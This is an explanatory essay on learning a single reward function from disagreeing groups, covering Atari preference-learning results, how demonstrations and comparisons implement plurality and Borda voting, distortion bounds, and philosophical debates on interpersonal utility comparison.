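| Pooling | 100 instructors with β = 2, 400 passengers with β = 1 | −0.10 | y |
| Pooling | 100 instructors with β = 4, 400 passengers with β = 1 | +0.08 | x |
| Tilting | λ = 1 | x chosen 63% of the time | x |
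| Tilting | λ = 2 | x chosen 42% of the time | y |

With tilting, group size affects only how precise the two estimates are, so tilting and pooling can disagree on the same data. With every coefficient set to 1, pooling puts y ahead and tilting puts x ahead. A strong tilt can also nearly remove an option that many people want. With λ = 5, the car would choose x only 5% of the time, although 80% of instructors and 30% of passengers chose it. Halpern and colleagues note that fine-tuning towards a learned reward can narrow a model's behaviour even when the reward supports a broader range of responses.

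Data volume, assumed reliability (β) and tilt strength (λ) all affect how much weight each group gets, but engineers set them for other reasons. The budget determines the amount of data, β is supposed to describe how noisy people are, and λ is supposed to stop the model from drifting too far from its training examples. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same point about reward models trained on the pooled answers of unrepresentative contractors, concluding that the resulting policy "optimizes an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences".

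Estimating reliability from the data doesn't settle which group is right. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) built a method that learns one reward function for everyone and a trust value for each expert. It ignores experts whose value is near zero and reverses the answers of those whose value is negative. They designed it to withstand saboteurs. In simulations with three reliable experts and one saboteur who always favoured the worse option, it found the right reward function in all 200 runs, but with one reliable expert and three saboteurs, it failed in all 200. Reversing every reward and every trust value leaves the probability of the answers unchanged, so the data can't show which side is right. The method follows the larger side, which Hosseini and colleagues call "a majority rule rather than a correctness guarantee".

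Such a method cannot distinguish someone with different aims from a saboteur. If we treat the instructors as one expert and the passengers as another, the method assigns negative trust to the instructors because the passengers' side is larger, and it counts each demonstration of x as evidence for y. The best fit is then a difference of −1.39, which favours y more strongly than the passengers do.

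### Nine Atari games

In their Atari study, Ibarz and colleagues trained a program to play nine video games without access to the score. An expert game tester had recorded between three and nine episodes of each game, and training then went as follows:

1. The program learns to imitate the expert and plays on its own.
2. An annotator watches pairs of clips from this play, each 1.7 seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal, or rejects the pair as impossible to compare.
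3. A neural network called the reward model learns to predict these answers.
4. The program keeps playing, now for the learned reward. The annotator judges clips of the new play, the reward model learns from the answers, and the cycle repeats for 50 million steps of play.

The largest version used 6,800 answers, 500 at the start and 6,300 during training. Other versions used a half, a quarter or a sixth as many. The expert continued to influence the program after the first step, because the recordings stayed in its memory throughout and an extra term in the training objective pushed it to value the expert's moves above the alternatives.

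In some runs the expert also influenced the reward model directly. Ibarz and colleagues matched each of the 1,000 clips in the first 500 pairs with a random clip of the expert's play and labeled the expert's clip as better without asking an annotator. These 1,000 extra comparisons made up two-thirds of the reward model's data at the start and about an eighth by the end. Labeling clips this way relies on the shared-reward assumption, because it presumes that the annotator would have preferred what the expert did.

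In most runs, the annotator was a program that compared clips by their true game score. In a smaller set, contractors gave the answers instead. In those runs, the expert shaped how the learner started and which moves it was trained to imitate, but only the contractors shaped the reward.

Combining demonstrations with preference answers beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games, and the program outplayed humans in Pong and in the racing game Enduro. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. But in several games the expert's demonstrations, the annotators' preferences and the score conflicted.

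In Montezuma's Revenge, a game that requires a lot of exploration, the expert averaged 33,220 points. The contractors rated clips lower when the character died, although the game doesn't deduct points for dying. The program learned to be passive, and it did much worse with the contractors' answers than with simulated ones. Labelling mistakes were part of the cause. Ibarz and colleagues estimated that contractors mislabelled 5% to 10% of the pairs. When they added errors at that rate to simulated answers, performance fell considerably in this game but only a little in most others.

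The best way to play Breakout is to tunnel through the wall of bricks and let the ball bounce around behind it. The expert never did this and averaged only 38 points, so ranking the expert's clips above the program's made the results worse. The contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the program sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart. The contractors had the same priority in Pong, where their answers also worked less well than simulated ones.

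Enduro is the clearest case of a weak expert. The expert's demonstrations averaged 641 points. The program reached about 1,600 from simulated answers alone, but only about 1,200 when the demonstrations and automatic comparisons were added. Ibarz and colleagues tried phasing out the pressure to imitate. This helped in Enduro but hurt in games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where the program depended on the expert, so no single weight for the expert suited every game.

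In Private Eye, the program did better when the expert had more influence. Points are so rare in this game that most pairs of clips contain none, so the simulated annotator had to call them equal. Adding these answers to imitation made performance much worse. When the automatic comparisons ranked the expert's clips above the program's, the score rose to about 52,000, compared with 42,500 for an earlier program that had learned from the true score.

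### Different aims or different skills

The Atari results mix two kinds of disagreement. People differ in *aim* if they have different reward functions, and in *skill* if they share a reward function but some pursue it better than others. A company can reasonably give less weight to a clumsy demonstrator, but giving less weight to someone with different wishes favors other people's wishes over theirs.

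Ibarz and colleagues separated the possible causes of a bad result by comparing types of run. With simulated answers, either the reward model failed to fit the answers or the program failed to pursue the learned reward. With contractors, it is also possible that they mislabelled clips or wanted something other than points. Runs with artificial mistakes helped to distinguish mislabelling from a difference in aim. By this comparison, the problems in Enduro and Private Eye were ones of skill and information, because the simulated annotator wanted exactly what the score measures. The preference for hitting the ball in Breakout and Pong looks like a difference in aim.

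The deaths in Montezuma's Revenge are harder to classify. Ibarz and colleagues interpret them as an attempt to teach the program by punishing a bad habit, so the contractors may have wanted a high score and chosen a poor way to convey it. Either way, the learner fits the reward function that the answers express. The study also measured every disagreement against the game score, which has no equivalent in a task like merging onto a motorway.

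In the usual formulas, a difference in skill can't explain a reversal, because a lower β moves a person's choices towards 50–50 but never past it. If the instructors and passengers shared a reward function and both had a positive β, the instructors could not choose x 80% of the time while the passengers chose it 30% of the time. But real people who lack skill often make the same mistake every time, as the Breakout expert did by consistently failing to tunnel. A learner that expects only random errors will treat such a habit as a preference.

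*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) shows how much harm shared mistakes can do even when everyone has the same aim. The paper simulates a grid with 20 shortcuts and up to 20 demonstrators, each of whom knew a different shortcut. With all 20 demonstrators, 19 ignored any given shortcut, and a standard method that pooled their behaviour treated the common behaviour as the desirable one. The truly best behaviour fell short under the learned reward by 0.56 with one demonstrator and by 0.55 with all 20, where 0 is ideal.

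The paper's own method makes a weaker assumption, that each demonstrator does at most a stated amount worse than the best possible. It keeps only the reward functions for which this is true of all of them. With 20 demonstrators, the shortfall dropped to 0.04. However, it needs a common aim even more than pooling does. If the instructors insist on x and the passengers on y, the only reward functions that make both groups nearly optimal are those that hardly distinguish x from y.

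Annotators often seem to have different aims. Zhang and colleagues examined samples of contested replies by hand and concluded that individual taste or an ambiguous request played a part in more than 75% of the disagreements. Annotators differed over how long a reply should be in 38% of cases in one dataset and 44% in the other. Errors in the replies, which annotators can miss or weigh differently, played a part in 14% and 24% of cases, respectively.

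### When differences average out

Differences of aim do not always spoil a merged reward. The best argument for pooling comes from Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*. They suppose that there is a common set of reward weights w*, and that each teacher i has slightly different weights:

w_i = w* + η_i

Each teacher's deviation η_i is drawn independently from the same distribution. Each teacher acts optimally under their own weights, and the learner sees one trajectory from each. The question is how well the learner can perform, as measured by the common weights w*.

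The first of the proof's two parts covers learners that match the teachers' average features, as two well-known methods of inverse reinforcement learning do. In the motorway example, such a learner leaves as much space and causes as much delay, on average, as the teachers do. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, behaviour with the same average features earns the same average reward. The learner therefore earns about as much average reward under w* as a policy that picks a teacher at random for each trip and drives as that teacher would.

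The second part shows that this random teacher is not bad. Write μ_i for the average features of teacher i's behaviour and μ* for those of the best behaviour by w*. The teacher chose μ_i, so w_i × μ_i is at least w_i × μ*, where × multiplies matching entries and adds them up. Substituting w* + η_i for w_i and rearranging gives

w* × μ* − w* × μ_i ≤ η_i × (μ_i − μ*)

The left side is the reward lost by following this teacher, measured by the common standard. The right side is small when the teacher's deviation is small, so following a slightly eccentric teacher loses little reward. Noothigattu and colleagues show that if each deviation follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected loss is at most proportional to d × σ, where d is the number of features.

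The guarantee has limits even when its assumptions hold. It can require many teachers. With two features and each future step discounted by 10%, about 53,000 teachers are enough to come within one point of the random teacher with 95% probability, on a scale where the total reward can't exceed about 14. The loss also doesn't go to zero as the number of teachers grows. Noothigattu and colleagues construct an example with three actions, where one is best according to w* but each is the favourite of exactly a third of the teachers. A different w*, with a different best action, produces the same split. No algorithm can distinguish the two situations, so in the worst case none can beat the random teacher.

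The theorem covers only demonstrations and treats all teachers as members of one population. To apply the same reasoning to instructors and passengers, we would have to assume that both groups deviate from the same w*, and that their deviations are small and come from the same distribution. We could then infer nothing about what someone wants from whether they are an instructor or a passenger. This might be roughly true if a company recruited everyone from the same pool and assigned them to the two groups at random.

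The argument fails if the groups differ systematically. Suppose the instructors' weights are w* + b_D + η_i and the passengers' are w* + b_P + η_i, where b_D and b_P are the same for every member of a group. As the company recruits more people, the random parts η_i average out, but b_D and b_P remain. If individual reward differences have a standard deviation of 1, the average over 400 people is off by only about 0.05 from random variation. The instructors and passengers in the two-merge example, however, stay 2.23 points apart no matter how many of them the company asks. The pooled estimate still contains a mixture of b_D and b_P, in proportions set by the amount of data and the assumed reliability.

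Instructors and passengers probably differ in this way, because instructors have chosen and trained for a profession with its own ideas of good driving, while passengers have to sit through the manoeuvre without controlling it. The preference for timid autonomous cars, mentioned earlier, also suggests a shift in one direction rather than scatter around a common standard. The contractors in the Atari study shared this kind of bias when they rewarded hitting the ball.

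Noothigattu and colleagues defend the idea of a common w* with an analogy from the philosopher John Rawls. Speakers of a language share a grammar even though they make mistakes when tired or distracted, and people may likewise share moral rules that they follow imperfectly. A shared rule is more plausible for not hitting pedestrians than for how long to wait on a ramp, where the two groups may have no common rule. Even a common rule would not be enough if everyone strayed from it in the same direction. In their ethics statement, Noothigattu and colleagues warn that learning from people whose values "are not centered around a reasonable moral system" may lead to undesirable behaviour.

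## Which voting rule does each kind of data apply?

Fitting one reward function to many people's choices is a form of voting, and the formulas for demonstrations and preference answers apply different voting rules. Two rules can rank the same options differently for the same voters, so instructors and passengers can seem to disagree even when the same people fill both roles.

Suppose the car can merge in three ways, relabelled here as A, B and C. In merge A the car takes a small gap at once, in B it waits for a medium gap, and in C it waits for a large one. The same 100 people give both kinds of data, and they rank the merges as follows.

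| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | C | B | A |
| 25 | B | C | A |

Everyone demonstrates their favourite, and in a comparison everyone picks the merge they rank higher.

### Demonstrations count first choices

Take an unrestricted reward function, which can give each merge any number independently of the others. If n(a) of the N people demonstrate merge a, the Boltzmann likelihood makes the logarithm of the probability of all the demonstrations

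sum over a of [ n(a) × β × r(a) ] − N × log( sum over c of exp(β × r(c)) )

At the best fit, changing any single reward slightly makes no difference to this quantity. Setting the derivative with respect to r(a) to zero gives

exp(β × r(a)) / sum over c of exp(β × r(c)) = n(a) / N

The left side is the predicted share of demonstrations for merge a, and the right side is the actual share. So r(a) equals log(n(a)) / β plus a constant, and the learner ranks merges by how often people demonstrated them. When each person demonstrates their favourite once, this is *plurality voting*, in which the option with the most first choices wins. Here A ranks first with 40 demonstrations, followed by C with 35 and B with 25. With β = 1 and A's reward set to 0, C gets −0.13 and B gets −0.47.

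Second choices don't affect the reward fitted to demonstrations. If the last 25 people switched to the ranking C, B, A, all 100 people would rank B second, but nobody would demonstrate it, so its fitted reward would fall without limit.

The derivation covers a single choice from a fixed list. On a longer drive, where the reward is a weighted sum of features, the learner matches the demonstrators' average features instead of counting how many people chose each option. If people sometimes demonstrate a merge other than their favourite, the counts reflect how likely people are, on average, to demonstrate each merge, so the rule is no longer pure plurality.

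*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) describes people as voting through their demonstrations. In one example, each person's most frequent demonstration counts as their vote, and the robot takes the action with the most votes. The designer chooses this plurality rule, whereas in the derivation above it follows from the likelihood.

Plurality also gives people a reason to demonstrate something other than their favourite. If the 35 people who favour C demonstrated B instead, B would beat A by 60 demonstrations to 40, and those 35 would get their second choice rather than their last. Fickinger and colleagues point out that this has a drawback, because people have to live through the inferior option to demonstrate it. They proved that, under plurality with three people and three options, one-ninth of possible preference profiles can be manipulated when people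 announce a favourite but not when they demonstrate it.

### Preference answers apply Borda's rule

Under the Borda rule, each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. Merge B gets 2 points from each of 25 people and 1 point from each of the other 75, for a total of 125. C gets 95 and A gets 80. Dividing by the maximum of 200 gives Borda scores of 0.625 for B, 0.475 for C and 0.40 for A. Each score is also the share of comparisons that the merge wins if the company pairs it equally often with each of the other two. For instance, B wins 60% of the time against A and 65% against C, which averages to 62.5%.

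The Borda theorem applies when the reward function is unrestricted and the company compares every pair of options equally often. In that case, if a best Bradley–Terry fit with finite rewards exists, it ranks the options by their Borda scores.

The proof is short. Let p(a, c) be the share of people who prefer a to c, let σ be the logistic function, and set β to 1. The best fit minimises

− sum over all a and c of [ p(a, c) × log σ(r(a) − r(c)) ]

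Setting the derivative with respect to r(a) to zero gives

sum over c of σ(r(a) − r(c)) = sum over c of p(a, c)

Both sums can include a itself, as a tie worth one-half. This adds the same half to every option's score, so the right side orders the options by Borda score. The left side is f(r(a)), where f(t) is the sum over c of σ(t − r(c)). The function f is the same for every option and always increases with t, because σ does. So one option has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. In the example, the fitted rewards are 0 for A, 0.20 for C and 0.61 for B.

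Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957. These early versions assumed the Bradley–Terry model was true. Anderson and others stated the result in nearly its present form in 2009.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) restated it for answers with *hidden context*, which is anything that influences an answer but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. This version doesn't assume a single reward function behind the answers, so it describes what the learner returns when the shared-reward assumption fails.

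They also showed that an option's Borda score is its average percentile across people's rankings. A person who finds one merge slightly better than the next therefore affects the score as much as a person who finds it much better. In their hypothetical example, a chatbot advises school pupils on applying to college, and most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The fitted reward then favours leaving the grant out, although mentioning it would help poorer pupils far more than it would bother the rest.

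Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Borda and average utility rank options identically if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every option. Advice about the Pell Grant doesn't meet this condition because people differ much more about it than about other advice.

Siththaranjan and colleagues ran a simulation in which average utility and the Borda score rank the options differently. They numbered the options from 0 to 1. Each option below 0.8 was worth its own number, and each option above 0.8 was worth twice its number half of the time and nothing otherwise. Average utility keeps rising past 0.8, but the Borda score drops by about half. The learned reward followed the Borda score.

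Hidden context also affects reward models trained on real data. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which some annotators had judged which chatbot reply was more helpful and others which was less harmful. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. A model trained on the helpfulness answers scored the harmful reply higher 52% of the time, and one trained on the harmlessness answers did so 4% of the time. For a model trained on both sets, the rate was 25%, although no annotator had been asked to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness.

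### One population, opposite rankings

The same 100 people produced two exactly opposite rankings of the merges: A, C, B from their demonstrations and B, C, A from their preference answers. If the company had taken the first ranking from instructors and the second from passengers, it might have mistaken the reversal for a sign that the two groups have opposed aims.

The difference in voting rules can't produce opposite rankings if everyone has the same reward function and follows the Boltzmann formula, because a higher reward then means both more demonstrations and more wins. Opposite rankings are therefore still evidence against the shared-reward assumption, but the disagreement may lie within each group instead of between them. The difference also can't reverse a ranking of only two options, since both rules then count how many people prefer each one, so it doesn't explain the earlier gap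 between instructors and passengers over merges x and y. With three or more options, giving instructors and passengers the same comparisons would be a fairer test of whether the two groups disagree.

Pooling the two kinds of data mixes the two rules. The same calculation shows that, with β = 1 throughout and every pair compared equally often, the pooled fit ranks merges by the number of demonstrations plus the number of comparisons won. Every pair is compared equally often if, for example, each person answers all three comparisons once.

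| Demonstrations per person | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 150 | 130 | B, C, A |
| 3 | 200 | 200 | 200 | tie |
| 4 | 240 | 225 | 235 | A, C, B |

With three demonstrations per person, the demonstrations and preference answers cancel out, so the best fit gives all three merges the same reward, as if people had no preference among them.

Tilting a base policy also mixes the voting rules. A policy that imitates the demonstrations chooses A 40% of the time, C 35% and B 25%. Tilting it by the reward from the preference answers, with λ = 1, reverses the order to B 36%, C 33% and A 31%.

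### Majority labels and near-duplicates

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, note that an election has a fixed list of candidates and usually a full ballot from each voter. In reward learning, annotators compare only a small sample of options, and the learned reward has to score options that nobody has seen. The voting rules above are therefore idealised descriptions, and common engineering choices can change them.

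One such choice is to collect several answers to each comparison and keep only the majority's, which Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems do. This replaces Borda's rule with the *Copeland rule*, which ranks options by how many others they beat by majority vote. The order in the example stays the same, because B beats both rivals and C beats A, but a majority of 51% now counts as much as one of 99%.

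The choice of options to compare also matters, because a Borda score is an average over rivals. Suppose 51 people prefer merge A to merge B and 49 prefer B. With only these two options, A wins. Now the company adds B′, a copy of B with slightly rougher braking, which everyone ranks just below B. Merge B beats B′ in all 100 comparisons, so B wins with a total of 149 to A's 102. The result between A and B therefore depends on a third option that nobody ranks first, which violates one of the conditions in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Under the Copeland rule, A would still win, because it beats each of the others 51 to 49.

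A near-duplicate can help an option in comparisons but hurt it in demonstrations by splitting its support. Suppose 45 people favour merge A and 55 favour waiting for a medium gap, but 28 of the 55 demonstrate merge B and 27 demonstrate its near-duplicate, B′. A comes first with 45 demonstrations. This is awkward for driving because no two merges are identical, so someone has to decide which ones count as the same.

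*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* reports an experiment in which a language model wrote descriptions of Paris and played annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard method gave descriptions of romance the highest reward, but when near-duplicates were added to the dataset, descriptions of art came first. The researchers' remedy weights each option in the dataset by the share of the space of possible options that lies closer to it than to any other option in the dataset, so near-duplicates divide a weight between them. This kept the rewards roughly stable, but it requires a measure of how similar two options are. The researchers make no claim about how common the problem is in practice.

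### Overruling a unanimous preference

An unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit always satisfies unanimity. If everybody prefers one merge to another, the preferred merge gets more points from every voter and so has a higher Borda score. Restricted reward functions, which practical systems need for scoring new options, can violate even unanimity.

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of speed and smoothness. Everyone likes smoothness, two-thirds of people like speed, and the other third dislike speed so much that it decides their answers. The company shows two comparisons:

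- One merge is 10 km/h faster than the other and equally smooth.
- One merge is 20 km/h faster than the other and one point smoother.

Two-thirds of people choose the faster merge in each comparison. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a two-to-one split implies a reward difference of ln(2) = 0.69, so the weight on speed must be 0.69 per 10 km/h. In the second comparison, the extra speed alone would then produce a difference of 1.39. To bring the difference back to 0.69, the learner gives smoothness a weight of −0.69 per point. The learned reward is therefore higher for the rougher of two equally fast merges, even though nobody prefers a rougher merge.

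In this example the company never compared two equally fast merges. Ge, Halpern and colleagues proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that such failures can occur even when the learner sees every annotator's preference on every pair. Their theorem covers rewards that are weighted sums of features and a broad family of fitting methods, including Bradley–Terry. These methods can also miss a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair. Taking majority votes first solves the second problem, but they also proved that any rule that learns weighted-sum rewards from majorities alone must sometimes violate unanimity. They designed a variant of the Copeland rule that meets both requirements.

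A more flexible reward function doesn't necessarily prevent the unanimity failure. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) extended the result to polynomials of any fixed degree and to small neural networks of any fixed width of at least two. They explain that disagreement between voters limits how large the weights can grow, so giving one comparison more influence leaves less for others. Comparisons that are more common, or that involve larger differences in features, have more influence. The learned reward can therefore go against a unanimous preference about a small or rarely shown difference.

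Hollender and Kraiczy's remedy is to choose the comparisons better. For weighted sums of features, and under some further assumptions, they restored unanimity by making the differences between compared options equal in size and evenly spread over all directions. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead changes the fitting algorithm, and reports fewer violations than with Bradley–Terry on both simulated and real preference data.

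Unanimity is rare in a large crowd, so Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more when the voters are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. It also matters for merging two groups of people, because we would expect a merged reward to preserve at least the wishes that instructors and passengers share.

### How much welfare can be lost?

Voting theorists measure the harm from missing information by *distortion*. Suppose each person's utility for each option lies between 0 and 1, on a scale comparable across people. A rule's distortion is the highest average utility of any option divided by the average utility of the option the rule picks, in the worst case over all populations. A rule with a distortion of 1 always picks an option with the highest average utility, while a rule with a distortion of 5 may pick one with only a fifth of that.

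Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated it for people who each answer according to their own Bradley–Terry model. If each person answers one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

which is about 2.5 for β = 5. This loss remains even with unlimited data, because of the ambiguity between populations described earlier.

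Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, proved that the distortion of Borda's rule is at most twice this amount, or about 5.1 for β = 5, however many options there are. The Copeland rule has the same upper bound. With β = 5 and 100 options, plurality's distortion can be close to 49, because similar options split the vote. They model first choices with the Boltzmann formula for a one-step demonstration, so the result applies directly to rewards learned from such demonstrations.

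This advantage of comparisons depends on how people make mistakes. In the older theory, voters rank options without error and each voter's utilities add up to 1. Plurality then has the lowest possible distortion of any deterministic rule, up to a constant factor, while Borda and Copeland can have unbounded distortion. Noise helps because, in the Bradley–Terry model, people make more mistakes when their preference is weaker, so the error rate indicates how strong the preference is. If real annotators answer consistently even when they hardly care, the more favourable bounds don't apply.

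The guarantee for Borda also weakens when developers keep a model close to a base policy. Gölz and colleagues measured distortion against the best policy that stays equally close. They found that the standard method's distortion can grow exponentially with β, and can be unbounded if the two options in a comparison are not drawn independently. Nash learning, an alternative that looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats in pairwise comparisons, has a distortion of about β/2 in all these settings.

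These figures describe the worst case, and a typical population may lose much less. Dai and Fleisig add that the concept doesn't transfer easily from elections, where the options are finite and each ballot usually covers all of them.

### Compromise or blandness

In the example with 100 people, Borda's rule makes an appealing choice. It picks merge B, which nobody ranks last and a majority prefers to each alternative. Plurality puts B at the bottom because it is the favourite of only 25 people. According to Halpern and colleagues, the usual defence of Borda is that it rewards broad acceptability and ranks polarising options lower. This seems a sensible property for a car that carries all sorts of passengers.

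Critics of Borda usually object to this same property. An option that everyone finds tolerable can beat one that many people love and some dislike, so a chatbot may learn to give inoffensive, forgettable replies. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) links this to models that feel like "the safe average", an effect that may come from the fitting formula as well as from deliberate safety training. Borda can also fail to choose an option that beats every other by majority vote, as it did with merge A after the company added B′.

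The Borda winner is not always a good compromise. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) gives an example with three strategies whose Borda totals are 4, 3 and 2. The second has the highest total utility, but it is not the best on any single question, so Borda picks the first. However, Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving full weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous, because a small group with very strong wishes could decide the outcome. Borda ignores how strong preferences are, and whether that is a fault depends on whether the strong preferences deserve full weight.

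Engineers can avoid Borda's rule by replacing the standard formula. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, constructed alternative fitting formulas whose best fits correspond to other classical voting rules. A company that used one of them for its passengers' answers would still be applying plurality to its instructors' one-step demonstrations, unless it also changed the formula for the demonstrations.

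## Can the strength of different people's preferences be compared?

A company might want a nervous passenger's dread of small gaps to count for more than an instructor's mild impatience. Borda's rule can't do this, because it uses only each person's ranking of the merges. The company would have to measure dread and impatience on a common scale, which it can't get from people's choices.

### Caring more or choosing more reliably

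The probability of a choice depends only on the product of β and the difference in reward, so two people who care to different degrees can have the same choice probabilities. Ann values merge A 2 points above merge B and has a β of 1. Cleo values A only 1 point above B but has a β of 2. The product is 2 for both, so each picks A in 88% of comparisons. If all of Cleo's reward differences are half of Ann's, they answer every question with the same probabilities, and no amount of data can show who cares more.

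A learner that sets β to 1 for everyone will infer that people who choose between two options at the same rates care equally about the difference. This default setting makes an *interpersonal comparison*, a claim about how one person's gain or loss compares with another's, and it can determine which merge the car makes. Suppose Ben prefers B to A in 73% of comparisons, so that his product is 1. If β is 1 for both Ann and Ben, merge A gives Ann 2 points more than B does and Ben 1 point less, so A has the higher total. If Ann's β is really 4 and Ben's is still 1, she values A only half a point above B, and B has the higher total. Ann and Ben would give the same answers in both cases.

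Assuming a higher β for the instructors can raise or lower their influence, depending on the method. It raised their influence when the learner pooled all the data, but it lowers it if the company learns a separate reward function for each group and adds the two. The instructors' 80-to-20 split between merges x and y fixes the product of β and the difference in reward at 1.39. With β = 0.02, the value that Bıyık and colleagues mostly used for demonstrations, the difference must be 69 points, which far outweighs the passengers' 0.85 points in the other direction. In the pooled fit, the same β left the instructors with almost no influence.

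Researchers can estimate how reliable people are relative to each other if they assume that everyone shares a reward function. In *Relatively Rational*, Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues (2024) use only the trainers' choices to learn both the utilities of the options and each trainer's rationality. They state that the ratios follow "given shared utilities". If Ann's log-odds were always twice Dan's, she would be rated twice as rational. But the answers would look the same if Ann instead cared twice as much as Dan about everything. A company therefore can't use the method to find out whether instructors care more than passengers, because it assumes that they share a reward function, which is the point in question.

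The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons described the same obstacle. In *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, List (2002) quotes his remark that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible to feeling than another, but that if the ratio were the same in all directions, "we should never be able to discover the difference".

An old argument supports treating equal reliability as equal strength. Francis Edgeworth proposed using the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive as a unit for everyone, and *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* defends the idea. Setting β to 1 for everybody is similar. For every person, a difference that leads them to choose the better option 73% of the time then counts as one point. The weakness is that people can notice a difference without caring about it. An instructor, for example,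 may detect a slight change in braking that most passengers would miss, and not mind it at all.

### Is there a fact to discover?

Philosophers and economists distinguish two kinds of interpersonal comparison. Comparing *levels* means judging whether Ann is better off in one situation than Ben is in another. Comparing *differences* means judging whether Ann gains more from a change than Ben loses. John Harsanyi, an economist who defended both kinds, explains in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008) that adding up people's utilities requires only comparable differences, because moving the zero on anyone's scale doesn't change how the options rank. A learner that adds or averages rewards therefore depends on differences. Harsanyi contrasts adding utilities with John Rawls's principle of favouring the worst-off, which requires comparable levels but not differences.

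The best-known sceptic is Lionel Robbins. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), he attacked the argument that an extra pound means less to someone who has many, so moving income from rich to poor must raise total utility. He accepted that each person values additional income less as their own income grows, but denied that this lets us compare how much two different people value it.

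Robbins supports this by contrasting two disagreements. If we disagree about whether Ann prefers one thing to another, we can ask Ann or watch what she does. But if we disagree about whether Ann gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than Ben gets from £2,000, Ann and Ben may each claim to feel more, and neither can look into the other's mind. Testing their blood, Robbins writes, would be "a test of blood, not satisfaction". If someone insisted that members of their caste enjoyed a given income ten times as much as everyone else, we might be indignant, but we could not refute them.

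Robbins didn't conclude that societies should stop making such comparisons. He thought that treating people as equally capable of satisfaction was a convenient convention, which we should defend on moral or practical grounds rather than present as a scientific finding. In a 1938 comment, reprinted as *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1997), he called the practical implications of the dispute "very slender". A company that sets every β to 1 has also adopted a convention and needs a reason for it.

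Harsanyi replies that we make these comparisons all the time, and that poor information makes them unreliable but not meaningless. Someone who can't use a concert ticket gives it to the friend who would enjoy the music most. To do this well, you have to imagine the concert as that friend would experience it, with their tastes instead of your own. Harsanyi writes the idea as

U_i(A) = V(A_i, R_i)

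where A_i is person i's position in situation A, including everything they have at their disposal, and R_i lists the psychological characteristics that make i's preferences differ from other people's. The function V describes the psychological laws that turn positions and characteristics into utility. Since R_i contains everything that distinguishes one person's preferences from another's, V is the same for everybody. To compare a fast merge for Ann with a slow one for Ben, we would put Ann's nerves and Ben's impatience into the same function.

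Harsanyi admits that nobody knows V, so we work with rough personal estimates and make our worst mistakes about people whose backgrounds differ from ours. Some cases may be hopeless, such as judging whether admirers of a very esoteric form of abstract art really enjoy it or deceive themselves, but Harsanyi thinks few moral or political decisions depend on such cases. Mathew Coakley, in *Interpersonal Comparisons of the Good*, likewise treats the difficulty as "epistemic not impossible".

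But even perfect psychology might not supply the common unit. Suppose V predicts all of Ann's and Ben's choices correctly, and we multiply its values by 10 whenever the characteristics are Ann's. The new function predicts the same choices but makes each of Ann's gains ten times as large relative to Ben's. Daniel Hausman raises a related objection in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995). We have some idea of the laws by which people acquire their preferences, but the comparison requires a law that specifies how well satisfied a set of preferences is on a measure common to everyone, and we have no evidence for such a law.

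### Preferring to be someone else

Another way to get a common scale is to ask people about *extended preferences*, which are preferences between being one person in one situation and being another person in a different situation. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) examines the idea with an example in which Makena prefers meat and Laurence prefers fish. Makena might also prefer being Makena and eating meat to being Laurence and eating fish. That preference ranks a situation for one person against a situation for another. If her preferences also cover lotteries over such situations, they imply the relative sizes of gains and losses.

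Greaves and Lederman defend the concept of extended preferences. It makes sense to say that John would prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus, even though John will never have to choose. But people's extended preferences may differ, and then we need to know whose to use. Harsanyi believed that fully informed and rational people would all have the same extended preferences, because the same psychological laws shape everyone's preferences.

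The philosopher John Broome objects that this argument confuses the causes of a preference with its objects. A nervous temperament may cause Ann to prefer slow merges, but it doesn't follow that everybody would make the same choice between being a nervous passenger in a slow merge and being a calm one in a fast merge.

Greaves and Lederman also reject Harsanyi's claim of agreement, and they argue that the approach fails in one of three ways, depending on how its defenders develop it:

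- It ranks people's lives in an order that conflicts with those people's own preferences about their lives.
- It leaves a massive number of comparisons undecided.
- It makes what is better for people depend on preferences in a holistic way that has no clear foundation.

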